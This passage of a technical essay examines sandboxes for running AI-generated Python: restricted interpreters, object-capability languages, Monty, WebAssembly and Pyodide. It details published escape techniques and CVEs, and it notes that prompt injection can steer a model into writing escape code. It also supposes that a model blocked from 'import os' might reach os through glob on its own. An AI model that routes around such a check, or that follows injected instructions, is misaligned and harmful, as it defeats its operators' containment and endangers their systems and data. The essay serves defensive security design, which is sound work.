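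A later release also checks values. In *New smolagents update*, a maintainer says that the interpreter inspects the result of every evaluation and blocks dangerous functions and modules. In terms of the graph, this checks the objects a program reaches instead of the arrows it follows, so renaming `os.system` no longer evades the check. The check still needs a list of dangerous objects. It also misses cases where a permitted library function uses a dangerous one internally and returns only a harmless result, because library code runs as ordinary Python, outside the interpreter's control.

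NVD's *CVE-2025-5120*, from July 2025, describes a flaw that let attackers use allowlisted modules and functions to run any code on the host. Version 1.17.0 fixed it.

In September of that year, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) reported another escape, CVE-2025-9959, in smolagents versions before 1.21.0. Natan Nehorai, who discovered it, showed that it worked even when the user had permitted no additional imports. The interpreter's check for attributes with double underscores was incomplete, and a program could bypass it by passing the forbidden name as a string to a method that looks up attributes. Interpreting the syntax tree hadn't prevented this escape, and the same technique worked against PraisonAI seven months after the flaw was published.

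The fix wasn't complete either. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (March 2026) concerns the parts of the interpreter that handle function calls, `with` blocks and assignments such as `+=`. An interpreter built this way has separate code for each kind of statement, so its developers must add the check to each one. It isn't clear how serious the flaw is, because the entry rates it under three versions of the same scoring system and the results are low, medium and high.

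JFrog advises against using the local interpreter at all. Nehorai suggests the library's WebAssembly executor as an alternative, although it has had a flaw of its own. In a post, the maintainer also warns that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe" and says that anyone who needs true isolation should run the code in a remote sandbox. Yet Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference page for version 1.25.0, still describes the local interpreter as "suitable for running untrusted code", which would mislead a developer who read only that page.

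The same page lists executors that run generated code in containers, virtual machines or WebAssembly, separately from the host's Python objects. The host and the sandbox exchange data as messages. Loading a pickle from the sandbox could run commands on the host, so the executors use JSON, a format for plain data, unless the user turns pickle on.

### Agenta and numpy

Agenta, an open-source platform for developing applications with language models, used RestrictedPython to run code that users wrote to evaluate a model's answers. The code ran on the server, inside Agenta's API process. Evaluations often involve arithmetic on large tables of numbers, so the developers allowed numpy, the standard library for this.

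INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026) describes how user code could run commands on the server as a result. One of numpy's internal modules had imported `inspect`, a standard Python library for examining running programs. Through it, the code could reach the table of every module the process had loaded, including `os`. This is the `glob.os.listdir` trick from the shop's scanner with a longer path. RestrictedPython's rule against names that begin with an underscore didn't apply, because no name on the path began with one.

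Agenta's developers first removed numpy from the allowlist, in version 0.48.1. This closed the hole but also took away the library that evaluation code was most likely to need. Many large Python libraries import system modules for their own use, so the developers would have faced the same choice with the next library users requested. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27952*, from version 0.60 onwards they replaced RestrictedPython with a different way of running the code.

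### vm2

JavaScript has a similar history. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes a module called `vm` that gives code its own set of global names, but the Node.js developers warn against using it for untrusted code. A popular add-on, vm2, tried to make running untrusted code safe by putting a proxy, a stand-in that forwards only permitted operations, around every object that passed between the host and the sandboxed code. In terms of the graph, vm2 tried to check every arrow that crossed the boundary.

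Researchers kept finding objects that crossed the sandbox boundary without a proxy. Many were errors or promises (objects that stand for a result that isn't ready yet), both of which JavaScript creates automatically in many places. After several critical escapes in the first half of 2023, the maintainers discontinued the project that July and recommended the isolated-vm library instead.

vm2's author later resumed releases, and in January 2026 he disclosed another critical escape, CVE-2026-22709. vm2 checked the functions that sandboxed code attached to one kind of promise, but JavaScript's asynchronous functions return another kind, which lacked the check. He fixed it in version 3.10.2.

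Isolated-vm gives the untrusted code a separate area of memory with its own copies of JavaScript's built-in objects, so the code has no reference to follow to the host's objects unless the host provides one. PT Security's page on PraisonAI recommends isolated-vm as well, although PraisonAI is a Python tool and isolated-vm runs only JavaScript. For Python code, a separate process or a WebAssembly version of Python gives the same kind of separation between objects.

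### Code that is mistaken rather than hostile

Developers who use restricted interpreters can reply that they built them for a different job. In an early version of the smolagents tutorial *Secure code execution*, Hugging Face wrote that its developers had used the local interpreter in many projects without ever seeing it damage the environment. The company conceded that the interpreter was "not watertight", since a program could use Pillow, a harmless image library, to save thousands of pictures and fill the disk. But it considered such behaviour unlikely if users had chosen the language model themselves.

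Restricting names is a reasonable defence against mistakes, since a mistaken program normally uses forbidden names openly. A time limit will stop an accidental endless loop. A program would not climb from an empty tuple through the class hierarchy to a shell command by accident. The known attacks may also have done little harm so far. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that researchers had demonstrated the flaw in Agenta, but did not record attackers using it.

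The argument from choosing a trustworthy model is weaker, because Nehorai's attack on smolagents needs only a prompt injection that gets such a model to write the attacker's code. It matters more to the shop who can write the text that the model reads. A restricted interpreter may be enough if the model reads only column headings that the manager typed, but if it also reads customers' comments, any customer can try to get it to write malicious code.

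When the interpreter refuses `import os`, a capable model may look for another route. If it uses `glob.os`, it has escaped just as an attacker would, even without intending to attack the shop. None of these advisories indicates how often models do this without a prompt injection.

Developers keep building restricted interpreters because they start immediately and need no containers or outside service. smolagents' interpreter also keeps variables from one program to the next, so a model can load the sales once and answer several questions about them. The shop can keep these benefits by running the restricted interpreter inside a sandbox. The interpreter would catch most mistakes early and return error messages that explain them to the model, and a program that got past it could still reach only the sales file.

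## Languages in which a program can use only what it is handed

The developers of the restricted interpreters described so far start with a language in which every object leads to many others, and try to cut the dangerous routes. Designers of object-capability languages leave those routes out. A program can use a file, a connection or any other object only if it holds a reference to it, and it can't forge a reference. The language has no ambient authority, so a program that starts with no references to anything outside itself can't affect anything outside.

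Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966 for an operating system shared by many users. Mark Miller later developed the version for programming languages, most fully in his 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*. In that version, a capability is an ordinary object reference, so a programmer can grant authority by passing one as an argument to a function.

### The shop's program with one argument

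In such a language, the model would write the shop's program as a function that receives the file:

```python
def total(sales):
    return sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(sales))
```

The example uses Python's notation, although Python is not an object-capability language. The tool opens `sales.csv` for reading, passes the open file to `total` and prints the result. The program doesn't need `open`, which would give it access to every file the manager can read, or `print`, which would give it the authority to write to the screen. The `csv` library only turns text into rows, so any program can safely have it.

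Name restriction worked only if R(S), everything the program could reach from its starting objects S, contained nothing forbidden. Here S contains the open file, `csv`, `sum` and `float`. The program can get text from the file and numbers from the text, but it cannot reach a network connection, so looking up the name `socket` will fail even if the program assembles that name from a column heading. The shop therefore needs no scanner to rule out the network. Its developers only have to check the four things they handed over, and only once.

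This works because a program can get a reference in only three ways:

- it receives the reference when it starts;
- it creates a new object;
- another object passes it the reference.

In the third way, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has access to both of them, as Miller and colleagues explain. If A → B means that A holds a reference to B, then passing a reference can add B → C only if A → B and A → C already exist, so B and C were already connected through A. A new object is connected only to its creator and to whatever the creator gives it. So if two groups of objects have no connection at the start, they will never have one.

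The shop's tool holds references to both the program and the network, and could connect them by mistake. The developers still have to write the tool correctly, but they don't have to know anything about the program.

### Handing over less, and taking it back

The sales file also contains customers' names and comments, which the program doesn't need. The tool can withhold the file and pass the program an object that returns only the amounts. Passing on only part of a power is called attenuation. It can restrict access much more finely than a file permission, which applies to the whole file.

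The tool can also take access back. Miller and colleagues describe a pair of objects for this, one that forwards requests and one that switches the forwarding off:

```python
def revocable(read):
    def forward():
        return read()
    def revoke():
        nonlocal read
        read = None
    return forward, revoke
```

The tool gives the program `forward` and keeps `revoke`. Once the tool has the total, it calls `revoke`, and `forward` stops working. If the program has passed `forward` to another object, that object loses access too, because the program never had the original reference to pass on. David Redell described the method in 1974. Later capability systems cached the result of following chains of forwarding references so that the chains wouldn't slow every access.

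In ordinary Python neither wrapper would protect anything, because a program can look inside a function and take out the variables it holds.

A single forwarder is enough when the answers are plain data. But if the tool passes the program a folder and the program uses it to get a file, switching off access to the folder doesn't affect the file, which the program now holds directly. A membrane solves this by wrapping every reference that crosses the boundary in either direction, including those returned as results, so that one switch can cut them all off. vm2's proxies were in effect an incomplete membrane.

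### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy published the standard example of what goes wrong without capabilities. In Miller and colleagues' simplified version, a compiler has permission to write to a file called BILL, where it records what each user owes. A user can also name a file to receive debugging output. One user names BILL, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The compiler used its authority over the file for the wrong purpose, at the request of a user who didn't have that authority. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

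Suppose the shop's tool gives generated programs a function `save_chart(filename, chart)`, which runs with the manager's authority. A program that can't open any file could still pass `payroll.csv` as the filename and overwrite the payroll file. If the function accepted an open file instead of a filename, a program could save a chart only to a file it already held.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two conditions. The weaker is that authority isn't ambient, so the compiler can keep one key for billing and use another, supplied by the user, for debugging. A careless compiler might still try every key it has until one works. The stronger is that nobody can name a file without also handing over the right to use it, so the user can't name BILL at all. The stronger condition implies the weaker one because every request has to name something, and naming it chooses the authority to use.

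Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities are more than another way of storing the permissions that operating systems already keep. People often assume the two are equivalent because, in a table with users down the side and files across the top, an access control list stores a column and a list of capabilities stores a row. Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to files. In practice, administrators write access lists for users they know, and in 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no access list system that treated each running process separately. The shop runs a new program for every question. To give every program different rights, it would need a new account each time if it used access lists, whereas with capabilities it passes different arguments.

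### What a language has to give up

The argument that separate groups of objects stay separate fails if programs have some other way to exchange references. Most popular languages provide several.

| Feature | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Global variables that any program can change | One program leaves a reference there and another picks it up | Allow only constants, or give each program its own globals |
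| Built-in objects that any program can change | A program replaces a function that other code relies on | Freeze them before untrusted code runs |
| Reflection that looks inside objects | A program takes the real file out of a read-only wrapper | Remove or restrict it |
| Libraries that open files by name | Any program that imports them has ambient authority | Hide those functions and pass open files instead |

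Joe-E applies such rules to Java. A Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that has passed a checker, which rejects mutable global variables and library functions that would give the program ambient authority. Other researchers made similar subsets of OCaml and Scheme. Hardened JavaScript (SES) freezes the language's built-in objects and runs untrusted code in a compartment whose only global variables are those the host supplies. In a language with frozen built-ins, an assignment like `math.floor = len`, which redefined an approved function in an earlier example, would fail.

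Joe-E's checker inspects code before it runs, as a blocklist scanner does. But it only has to determine whether the program follows a set of rules, like Native Client's validator.

### Advertisements in JavaScript

Web advertising was an early large-scale test of these ideas. A publisher's page runs JavaScript from advertisers the publisher has never met, some of whom are criminals. In September 2009, a fraudster posing as the telephone company Vonage bought space on the *New York Times* site and used it to push fake antivirus software.

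ADsafe, Dojo Secure and Jacaranda accepted only advertisements written in a safe subset of JavaScript. The subset banned global variables, code built at run time, and property names computed at run time unless they went through a checking library. An advertisement was supposed to reach only the objects the page gave it. But the three systems used a blocklist for property names, forbidding certain dangerous ones, such as `constructor`, and permitting all others.

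The designers had checked that the permitted properties were safe on an empty page, but JavaScript lets a real page add methods to the built-in types. If a page adds a method to all strings, every advertisement on the page can call it, because every advertisement has strings.

Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly had built a formal model of JavaScript and were proving that a checker of this kind was correct when they noticed that the host page could undermine its own security by adding methods. They told ADsafe's designers, who put a warning to publishers in the documentation. The three then studied object capabilities directly. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), they write that if applications receive capabilities that don't overlap, a sound framework should prevent them from interfering with each other while still letting them interact with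 the user and the page.

Finifter, Weinberger and Barth (2010), in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets*, checked whether publishers followed ADsafe's warning on 90 of the 100 most popular websites in the United States. They used a modified browser that recorded which objects held references to which others. The browser first marked everything an advertisement could reach on an empty page. Then it loaded the real page and recorded each new reference from a marked object to an unmarked one. In effect, they measured how much R(S) grew once the page had loaded.

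Of the 90 sites, 53 exposed something new and 33 exposed at least one method that an advertisement could have used to take over the page. The researchers call 33 a lower bound because they may have missed some new arrows or working attacks. But none of these attacks had happened. The 33 sites would have been vulnerable if they had carried ADsafe advertisements, and a site that adopted ADsafe might have read the warning first.

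Some of the dangerous methods looked harmless. The magazine *People* had added one that returned the last few characters of a string. To save time, the method returned the object it was working on if the string was already short enough. In JavaScript, that object depends on how a program calls the method, so an advertisement could call it in a way that returned the page's global object.

Finifter and colleagues replaced the blocklist of properties with an allowlist. Their version, Blancura, requires every property name in an advertisement to begin with a prefix unique to that advertisement. The advertisement can't call a method named `right`, because its code can only use a name like `BLANCURA_GUEST1_right`, which doesn't exist. Blancura adds a second entry, under the prefixed name, for each built-in method that the designers have vetted. The change took 43 lines of code and had no measurable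 effect on running speed. A small gap remains because JavaScript calls some methods implicitly, such as the one that converts an object to text, and a page might have replaced those with unsafe versions.

Google's Caja instead rewrote each program so that it checked every property access at run time. In tests that only read or wrote properties, Caja's smaller subset of JavaScript ran about 20% slower than the original. The larger subset, which accepted more existing code, was 1,493% slower at reading and 1,000% slower at writing. Real programs also do other work, so they would have slowed down less, but the gap between the two subsets shows how much speed was lost by keeping the language's familiar features.

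A proof about a subset also does little to rule out errors in the library that connects the subset to the page. Politz and colleagues (2011) checked ADsafe's source code with a type system written for the purpose and found several bugs.

These projects have mostly ended. According to wal.sh's *JavaScript Security*, Google archived Caja in January 2021, and ADsafe's website no longer exists.

### Java's call stack

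Java's sandbox for untrusted programs worked on a different principle. When a program tried to open a file, the Security Manager examined the call stack, the chain of functions that had led to the request, and allowed the request only if every function in the chain belonged to code with the necessary permission. An untrusted program therefore couldn't get a trusted library to open a file for it.

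This inspection was sometimes too strict. A library might need to read a font file to draw text for a program with no right to read files, so Java let trusted code end the inspection early, before its callers' rights were checked. Every piece of code that did so was a potential confused deputy, and Java's standard library is very large. Holzinger and colleagues (2016) studied 87 public Java exploits and traced them to nine weaknesses, including confused deputies. Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 (JEP 411) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (JEP 486).

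A language without ambient authority doesn't need to inspect the stack. The library, but not the program, would hold a reference to the font file, and the program couldn't make the library open a different one.

### Objections to capabilities

The oldest objection to capabilities is that they spread. In 1984, W. E. Boebert considered a system with a secret level and a public level, in which information may flow up but not down. Alice works at the public level and can write to a file called Low, which Bob can read from the secret level. Alice puts her capability to write to Low in the file. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into Low.

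Miller and colleagues accept Boebert's reasoning but reject his premise that anyone who can send data can send a capability in it. Nearly all capability systems keep data and capabilities separate, so Bob can read the text in Low but cannot take a capability from it. Jonathan Shapiro, one of the paper's three authors, had already helped to verify formally that a system with separate controls on the two can enforce the rule. Boebert's argument holds where a capability is just a string of characters, as in the research system Amoeba. It would also hold for the shop if the tool gave a program a password or a secret web link, since the program could print it.

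Dan Wallach and others put the objection differently in a 1997 paper on Java security. Two programs that can exchange references can share their powers without the system's involvement, so anyone who grants a capability has to trust the recipient to protect it. That is true, but it assumes the recipient has another program to share with, and the shop's program has only a list of sales.

The second objection is that nobody can take a capability back. This is literally true, because a program that holds `forward` will always hold it, but `forward` does nothing once the tool has called `revoke`. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that theorists had "proved" revocation impossible because they analysed only the arrangement of references and ignored the behaviour of the objects in between. In a diagram of references, a forwarder looks the same whether or not it forwards anything.

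It is harder to settle by argument whether people can work with capabilities. Purdue University's lecture slides include the questions of how one user would share a file with another and whether the roles of programmers and administrators would become mixed up. The security researcher Peter Gutmann wrote in 2015 that one can demolish all sorts of myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice, and he compared "Capability Myths Demolished" to an imaginary "Monorail Myths Demolished". Reviewers for the 2003 USENIX Security conference hadn't been persuaded either and rejected the paper, as Miller himself announced.

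Gutmann has a point about practice. Most of the systems that Miller and colleagues cite are research projects, and mainstream operating systems didn't adopt their approach. But switching was hard mainly because existing software was written to open files by name. A model writes each program from scratch and can use whatever functions the tool's description lists, so the usability objection is weaker for generated code than it was for operating systems.

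### Monty

Monty is an interpreter for model-written Python that follows this approach. The company Pydantic, known for a Python library that validates data, wrote it from scratch in the language Rust. Pydantic's *Security Model* states that a program in Monty can't read a file, read an environment variable, open a connection or start another program unless the host has provided a way. Monty doesn't block these operations. Its interpreter contains no code that performs them. (By default, programs can tell the time and get random numbers, but the host can switch both off.)

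When a program calls something from outside, the interpreter pauses and sends the host a description of the request, and the host decides what to do. The host can supply functions, objects, modules or folders. For the shop, the last is the simplest:

```python
with (
    MountDir(mode="read-only", host_path="shop/sales", virtual_path="/data") as folder,
    Monty() as pool,
    pool.checkout() as session,
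):
    session.feed_run(generated_code, mount=folder)
```

The program can now read `/data/sales.csv` but can't open or detect any other file on the machine. Monty shares whole folders this way, so the manager should put the sales file in its own folder. Monty opens the folder once, at the start, and looks up every path relative to it, so a path such as `../payroll.csv` can't lead outside the folder.

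When the host supplies an object, the program can use only the attributes and methods on an allowlist, which is empty by default. As in a membrane, any object that a method returns must be wrapped, and the call raises an error unless the host has chosen how to wrap it.

Pydantic warns that it can't guarantee the safety of what the host gives the program. A host function that fetches any web address gives the program access to the whole network, and one that reads any path is a confused deputy like `save_chart`. An earlier Pydantic tool, mcp-run-python, failed by giving generated code an unsafe object. It ran Python inside a JavaScript program, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that the Python code could use a bridge to its JavaScript host to take over the server.

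#### The bounty

In spring 2026, Pydantic put Monty on the internet with a secret hidden behind it and offered $5,000 to the first person to extract the secret. Pydantic received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs succeeded in less than 48 hours.

He exploited an error in how Monty manages memory rather than finding a path through the references. Like most interpreters, Monty has a garbage collector, which finds objects that the program can no longer reach and frees their memory. It starts from a set of objects known to be in use and follows references from there. The developers had omitted from this set any list that was being sorted. A program could therefore make the collector free a list during a sort, then write arbitrary bytes to the same memory.

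Rust normally rules out such errors, but Pydantic had written a few sections in the language's "unsafe" mode, where the programmer must guarantee correctness. One of those sections kept treating the bytes as a list. In the capability model, the program had forged a reference. Pydantic believes the same mistake would have caused only a crash without the unsafe code.

The contest also had a mistake in what the host handed over. One participant wrote to a fake secret file, and others read it and thought they had won. Pydantic traced this to a confusing component for supplying files, which its own author had misused. Participants who should have been separate could all change the same file, which connected them as a mutable global variable would.

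Pydantic fixed the memory error in version 0.0.16 and rechecked the remaining unsafe sections. It called the discovery of only one vulnerability a testament to Monty's design, although it also paid $300 for a weakness in the contest's file system. The number of requests is not much evidence either way, since one skilled person succeeded in under two days. Pydantic admits that the collector's design doesn't rule out another omission of the same kind.

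A second round began at the end of May. Nobody escaped, but participants reported crashes and faults in the resource limits, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. Pydantic then scheduled a third round for August, with a bounty of up to $20,000. As with Anderson's tiger teams, whether anyone succeeds depends partly on who takes part.

#### What happens after an escape

During the first round, Monty ran inside the application that used it. Prefect, a software company that uses Monty and helped pay for the second bounty, noted in Pydantic's announcement that an escape from an interpreter run this way compromises the host. Monty now runs in a separate process that starts with no environment variables, so passwords stored in the application's environment are not in its memory. But Monty adds no container or system-call filter, so a program that broke out of the interpreter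 on the manager's machine would presumably have the manager's ambient authority again, including access to the payroll.

Pydantic reuses each of these processes for up to 1,000 sessions by default, so a program that took over a process could spy on later users. Hosts whose users don't trust each other should limit each process to one session. They should also set time limits, because holding few references doesn't stop a program from running forever, and Monty's local version has no overall deadline unless the host sets one.

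The advantage is speed. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 1.2 milliseconds to start a sandbox and run ten commands, compared with 900 milliseconds for a local Docker container. The comparison favors Monty, which takes a process from a pool that is already running and keeps the state from earlier commands, while the container starts from nothing and reruns them. Even so, Monty is fast enough that a tool could start a new session for every question.

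The drawback is a smaller language. Willison (2026) had a coding agent review a release in May and reported in *pydantic-monty investigation* that Monty leaves out large parts of Python, though unsupported features generally produce a clean error. The documentation for Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still describes the project as experimental. Monty also can't call native machine code, which would be outside the interpreter's control, so it can't load numpy, whose core is compiled C. Adding up one column doesn't require numpy, but a shop that wants forecasts or charts will probably need libraries that Monty can't load.

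## WebAssembly and the functions its host supplies

WebAssembly can run the libraries that Monty can't load. It is a format for compiled code, first made for web pages and now also common outside browsers. The Python interpreter and the core of numpy are written in C, so developers can compile them to WebAssembly. The generated program stays ordinary Python text, and the interpreter that runs it is inside the sandbox.

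A file of WebAssembly code is called a module, and the application that loads it is the host. The host uses a runtime to check and execute the module. Every browser contains a runtime, and Wasmtime is a widely used one for servers.

### How a module runs

This small module, in WebAssembly's text form, adds up the shop's sales:

```text
(module
  (import "shop" "next_amount" (func $next (result f64)))
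  (func (export "total") (param $rows i32) (result f64)
    (local $sum f64)
    (loop $again
      local.get $sum
      call $next
      f64.add
      local.set $sum
      local.get $rows
      i32.const 1
      i32.sub
      local.tee $rows
      br_if $again)
    local.get $sum))
```

The second line declares a function that the host must supply. Each call to it returns the next amount. The rest of the code calls the function once for every row and adds up the results.

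The runtime validates the whole module before running any of it. It tracks the type of every value that one instruction in a function leaves for the next. For example, `f64.add` needs two 64-bit floating-point numbers, and the two lines above it supply them. The runtime also checks the jumps. `br_if $again` can go only to the start of the loop around it, and WebAssembly has no instruction that jumps to an address the program computes. Native Client had to round such addresses to keep the jumps safe.

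This module has no memory of its own, but most modules have a linear memory, which is a single row of bytes numbered from zero. If the memory is L bytes long, a module may read or write k bytes at address a only if

a + k ≤ L

Memory comes in units of 65,536 bytes. A module with one unit can read four bytes at address 65,532, but the runtime stops it from reading four at 65,533. The host's memory has no address in this numbering, so the module can't refer to it. The module can't access return addresses either, because Wasmtime keeps them in memory that only the runtime can access. Overwriting a return address is a classic way to take control of an ordinary C program.

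When a WebAssembly program chooses a function while running, it gives the function's position in a table. The runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there takes and returns values of the expected types. A faulty module can still call the wrong function of the right type, but such a call can't reach a function outside the table.

No WebAssembly instruction opens a file or a network connection. As *WADE* (2026) explains, a module has to do such things through functions it imports from the host. The core specification doesn't describe these functions. It defines only an abstract interface and leaves the host to provide the connection to the outside world, according to W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface*.

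### What the host's functions allow

WebAssembly therefore offers two guarantees. A module can't touch the host's memory, which depends only on the runtime working correctly. A module also can't do anything outside its own memory except through the functions it imports, so how much protection this gives depends on those functions. WebAssembly's *Security* covers both guarantees, stating that applications can't leave the sandbox without going through the appropriate interfaces and that each module is subject to its host's policies.

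Earlier, D(f) stood for everything that a function f can do under some choice of arguments, and F for the forbidden operations. If I is the set of functions that a module imports, the sandbox enforces the policy if

D(f) ∩ F = ∅ for every f in I

This is the condition for an allowlist, but it is much easier to check here. Python's libraries are inside the module and must use the same imports as the program, so it doesn't matter whether a program reaches `os.listdir` by name or through `glob`. The shop's developers only have to examine the functions in I.

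However, if they add a convenience function that runs any text it receives as a command on the host, the module can delete the manager's files even though it still can't read the host's memory.

*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a program that uses several online services. The server compiles the program to WebAssembly and gives it a single imported function, `CALL`, which the paper explains lets the server check every effect the program has on the outside. If the program fails halfway and the server runs a repaired version, the server replays the results of the writes that had already succeeded instead of performing them again. This is useful for any tool that lets a model retry. However, how much the single import restricts the program depends on which services `CALL` accepts.

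### Folders as capabilities

Most programs need files, and writing new host functions for every application would be tedious. The WebAssembly System Interface, WASI, is a standard set of functions for resources such as files, clocks and connections. It applies the object-capability model to compiled code. WASI's *Security* states that code running under it has no ambient authority and can perform only the operations that the host explicitly grants.

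For files, the host opens a folder before the module starts and hands it over. With Wasmtime, the shop's tool could do this in one line of Rust:

```rust
builder.preopened_dir("shop/sales", "/data", DirPerms::READ, FilePerms::READ)?;
```

When the generated program calls `open("/data/sales.csv")`, code inside the module maps `/data` to, say, folder number 3. It then calls an imported function with that number and the remaining path, `sales.csv`. The runtime looks up number 3 in its own list of what this module has open, follows the path without leaving the folder, checks that the module may read, and returns a new number for the open file. If the module passes a number that is not in the list, the runtime returns an error.

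According to Wasmtime's documentation, this lets the host give untrusted code access to particular folders at run time without changing file-system permissions. The shop would also have to grant access to the folder containing Python's standard library, which holds nothing secret.

The functions behind this interface are part of the trusted computing base, and they have had bugs. Abbadini, Beretta and colleagues (2023) warned that a faulty check in one of them could let a module read a folder it had not been given access to. Julia's *JLSEC 2026 1368* describes a related flaw in Wasmtime, whose functions for renaming and linking files checked folder permissions but not file permissions. A module could therefore overwrite files that the host had marked as read-only. The shop's line above also makes the folder read-only, so its files would presumably have been safe. In both cases the module's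 memory was properly isolated, but a host function did not check permissions correctly.

### Figma's plugins

Figma, a browser-based design tool, shows why a company might move from a sandbox like vm2 to WebAssembly. In 2019 Figma let outside developers write plugins in JavaScript. It first ran them in the browser's own JavaScript engine, with a separate set of global variables and wrappers around the objects that plugins shared with the rest of the page. Researchers then found ways for sandboxed code to reach objects outside the sandbox.

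Figma replaced this with QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter written in C, which it compiled to WebAssembly. A plugin's objects are now bytes in the module's memory and the page's objects are outside it, so no chain of references connects them unless Figma's code creates one. Plugins run more slowly as a result, because an interpreter is slower than a browser engine that compiles JavaScript to machine code.

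### Seven products with a route back to JavaScript

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, much as Figma compiled a JavaScript interpreter. Developers can load it into a JavaScript application with a couple of lines of code. It comes with popular packages such as numpy and pandas, so it seems well suited to running generated data-analysis code.

At the DEF CON 34 security conference on 7 August 2026, two researchers from the company Cyera presented seven products that had used Pyodide in this way and failed to contain the code. The products blocked modules by name, typically `os`, `subprocess` and `js` (Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript). *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) reports that in all seven, Python could still reach the JavaScript host by a lower-level route.

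The route existed because of how Pyodide is built. C programs expect an operating system, and WebAssembly has none, so Emscripten, the compiler that produces Pyodide, generates a layer of JavaScript that imitates one, including an in-memory file system. The layer also contains functions that run text as JavaScript in the host, which is useful when porting a C program to a web page. A Python program could call these functions through the standard library module for calling C functions directly. In terms of the condition above, the set I contained a function f for which D(f) was nearly everything the host could do.

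WebAssembly's first guarantee held throughout, as nobody read or wrote the host's memory from inside the module. A function supplied by the host made that unnecessary. The developers had restricted Python's names from inside the module, where the untrusted code also runs. In *Cellbreak*, Tokarev (2026) also got past the restrictions in the spreadsheet Grist by following references from one Python object to another, as attackers did with PraisonAI.

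| Product | Purpose | JavaScript host | Identifier and severity (of 10) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | automating workflows | Node.js | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | moved Python to a separate runner |
| Grist | spreadsheets | Node.js | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Cohere Terrarium | running generated code | Node.js | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | archived the project without a fix |
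| smolagents | AI agents | Deno | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | removed the WebAssembly executor |
| langchain-sandbox | running generated code | Deno | none | archived the project |
| stlite | packaging data apps | Node.js, as an option | none | left isolation to whoever deploys it |
| cibuildwheel | building and testing Python packages | Node.js | none | left isolation to whoever deploys it |

After the first two discoveries, Tokarev and Pearl used a checklist to pick likely candidates, so the seven are not a random sample. They did not test the other Pyodide projects their search found. They describe demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

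The severity scores don't reflect some differences in who could carry out an attack. An attacker on n8n needed an account with permission to create or edit workflows, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail*. They could then run commands with n8n's privileges, and n8n holds the passwords and access tokens for every service its users have connected. An attack on Grist required only that someone open a malicious spreadsheet, but it worked only on servers whose operators had chosen Pyodide. Grist's own hosted service and many institutions use gVisor, a sandbox with its own kernel that Grist had long recommended.

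n8n had already started to offer a separate Python runner in version 1.111.0, as Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* explains, and it became the default in 2.0.0. Grist released its fix on 20 January 2026, three weeks after Tokarev's report.

Cohere's Terrarium shows that fixing one flaw in the interface doesn't make the rest of it safe. Terrarium gave Python a small set of JavaScript objects, including a stand-in for a web page, which the developers had written as an ordinary JavaScript object. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes how code could follow the stand-in's inherited properties back to Node.js. Cohere fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-5752, but the fix didn't address the separate route through the C functions, and Cohere then archived the project. Terrarium was meant to run inside a container, so code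 that escaped from Pyodide was still in the container, though with an administrator's rights there.

In the first half of 2026, Hugging Face removed smolagents' WebAssembly executor, which JFrog had suggested as a safer choice than smolagents' Python interpreter.

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel have a reasonable case for changing nothing. A stlite application normally contains its own developer's code, and by default it runs in a part of the desktop program that is already sandboxed. cibuildwheel runs a package's tests, which have the full authority of the build machine when they run without Pyodide. Neither tool is offered as a way to contain untrusted code. Tokarev and Pearl accept that a library can leave isolation to its users if this is clearly documented. They are more critical of products whose execution environment is presented as isolated, as Terrarium's was.

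### Node.js and Deno

The harm an escape can do depends on the JavaScript host. By default, Node.js lets a program do anything that the user running it may do. If the shop ran Pyodide in Node.js under the manager's account, a program that reached JavaScript could read the payroll, start other programs and read any passwords in the environment variables. According to NVD's entry for the Grist flaw, *CVE-2026-24002 Detail*, Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". The entry lists gVisor as a workaround.

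Deno, another program for running JavaScript outside the browser, refuses access to files, the network, environment variables and other programs unless the user grants it at the start. The shop could run

```text
deno run --allow-read=shop/sales,pyodide host.js
```

where `pyodide` is the folder with the interpreter's own files. Generated code that got out of Pyodide could then read the two folders, but Deno wouldn't let it send the sales to an attacker's server. The permissions apply to the whole process, so this works only if `host.js` is a small program that does nothing else. If the shop's main application ran in the same process, it would need permission to use the network, and the escaped code would have that permission too.

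Products often grant more than this. smolagents gave Deno permission to start other programs so that agents could use their tools, and Deno's limits don't apply to the programs it starts. Pydantic's mcp-run-python gave generated code too much network access, which let it contact services on the host machine, according to OSV's *GHSA-6fgp-m6q4-j3q5* (2026). Grist has a setting that skips Deno, and Tokarev warns that turning it on brings back the original risk.

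In langchain-sandbox, Tokarev and Pearl found a way to run commands without going through Deno's usual function for running them, and they say the permission setting therefore had no effect. If they are right, Deno's check failed Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Deno limits what code can do after an escape, but it is also software and has gaps of its own.

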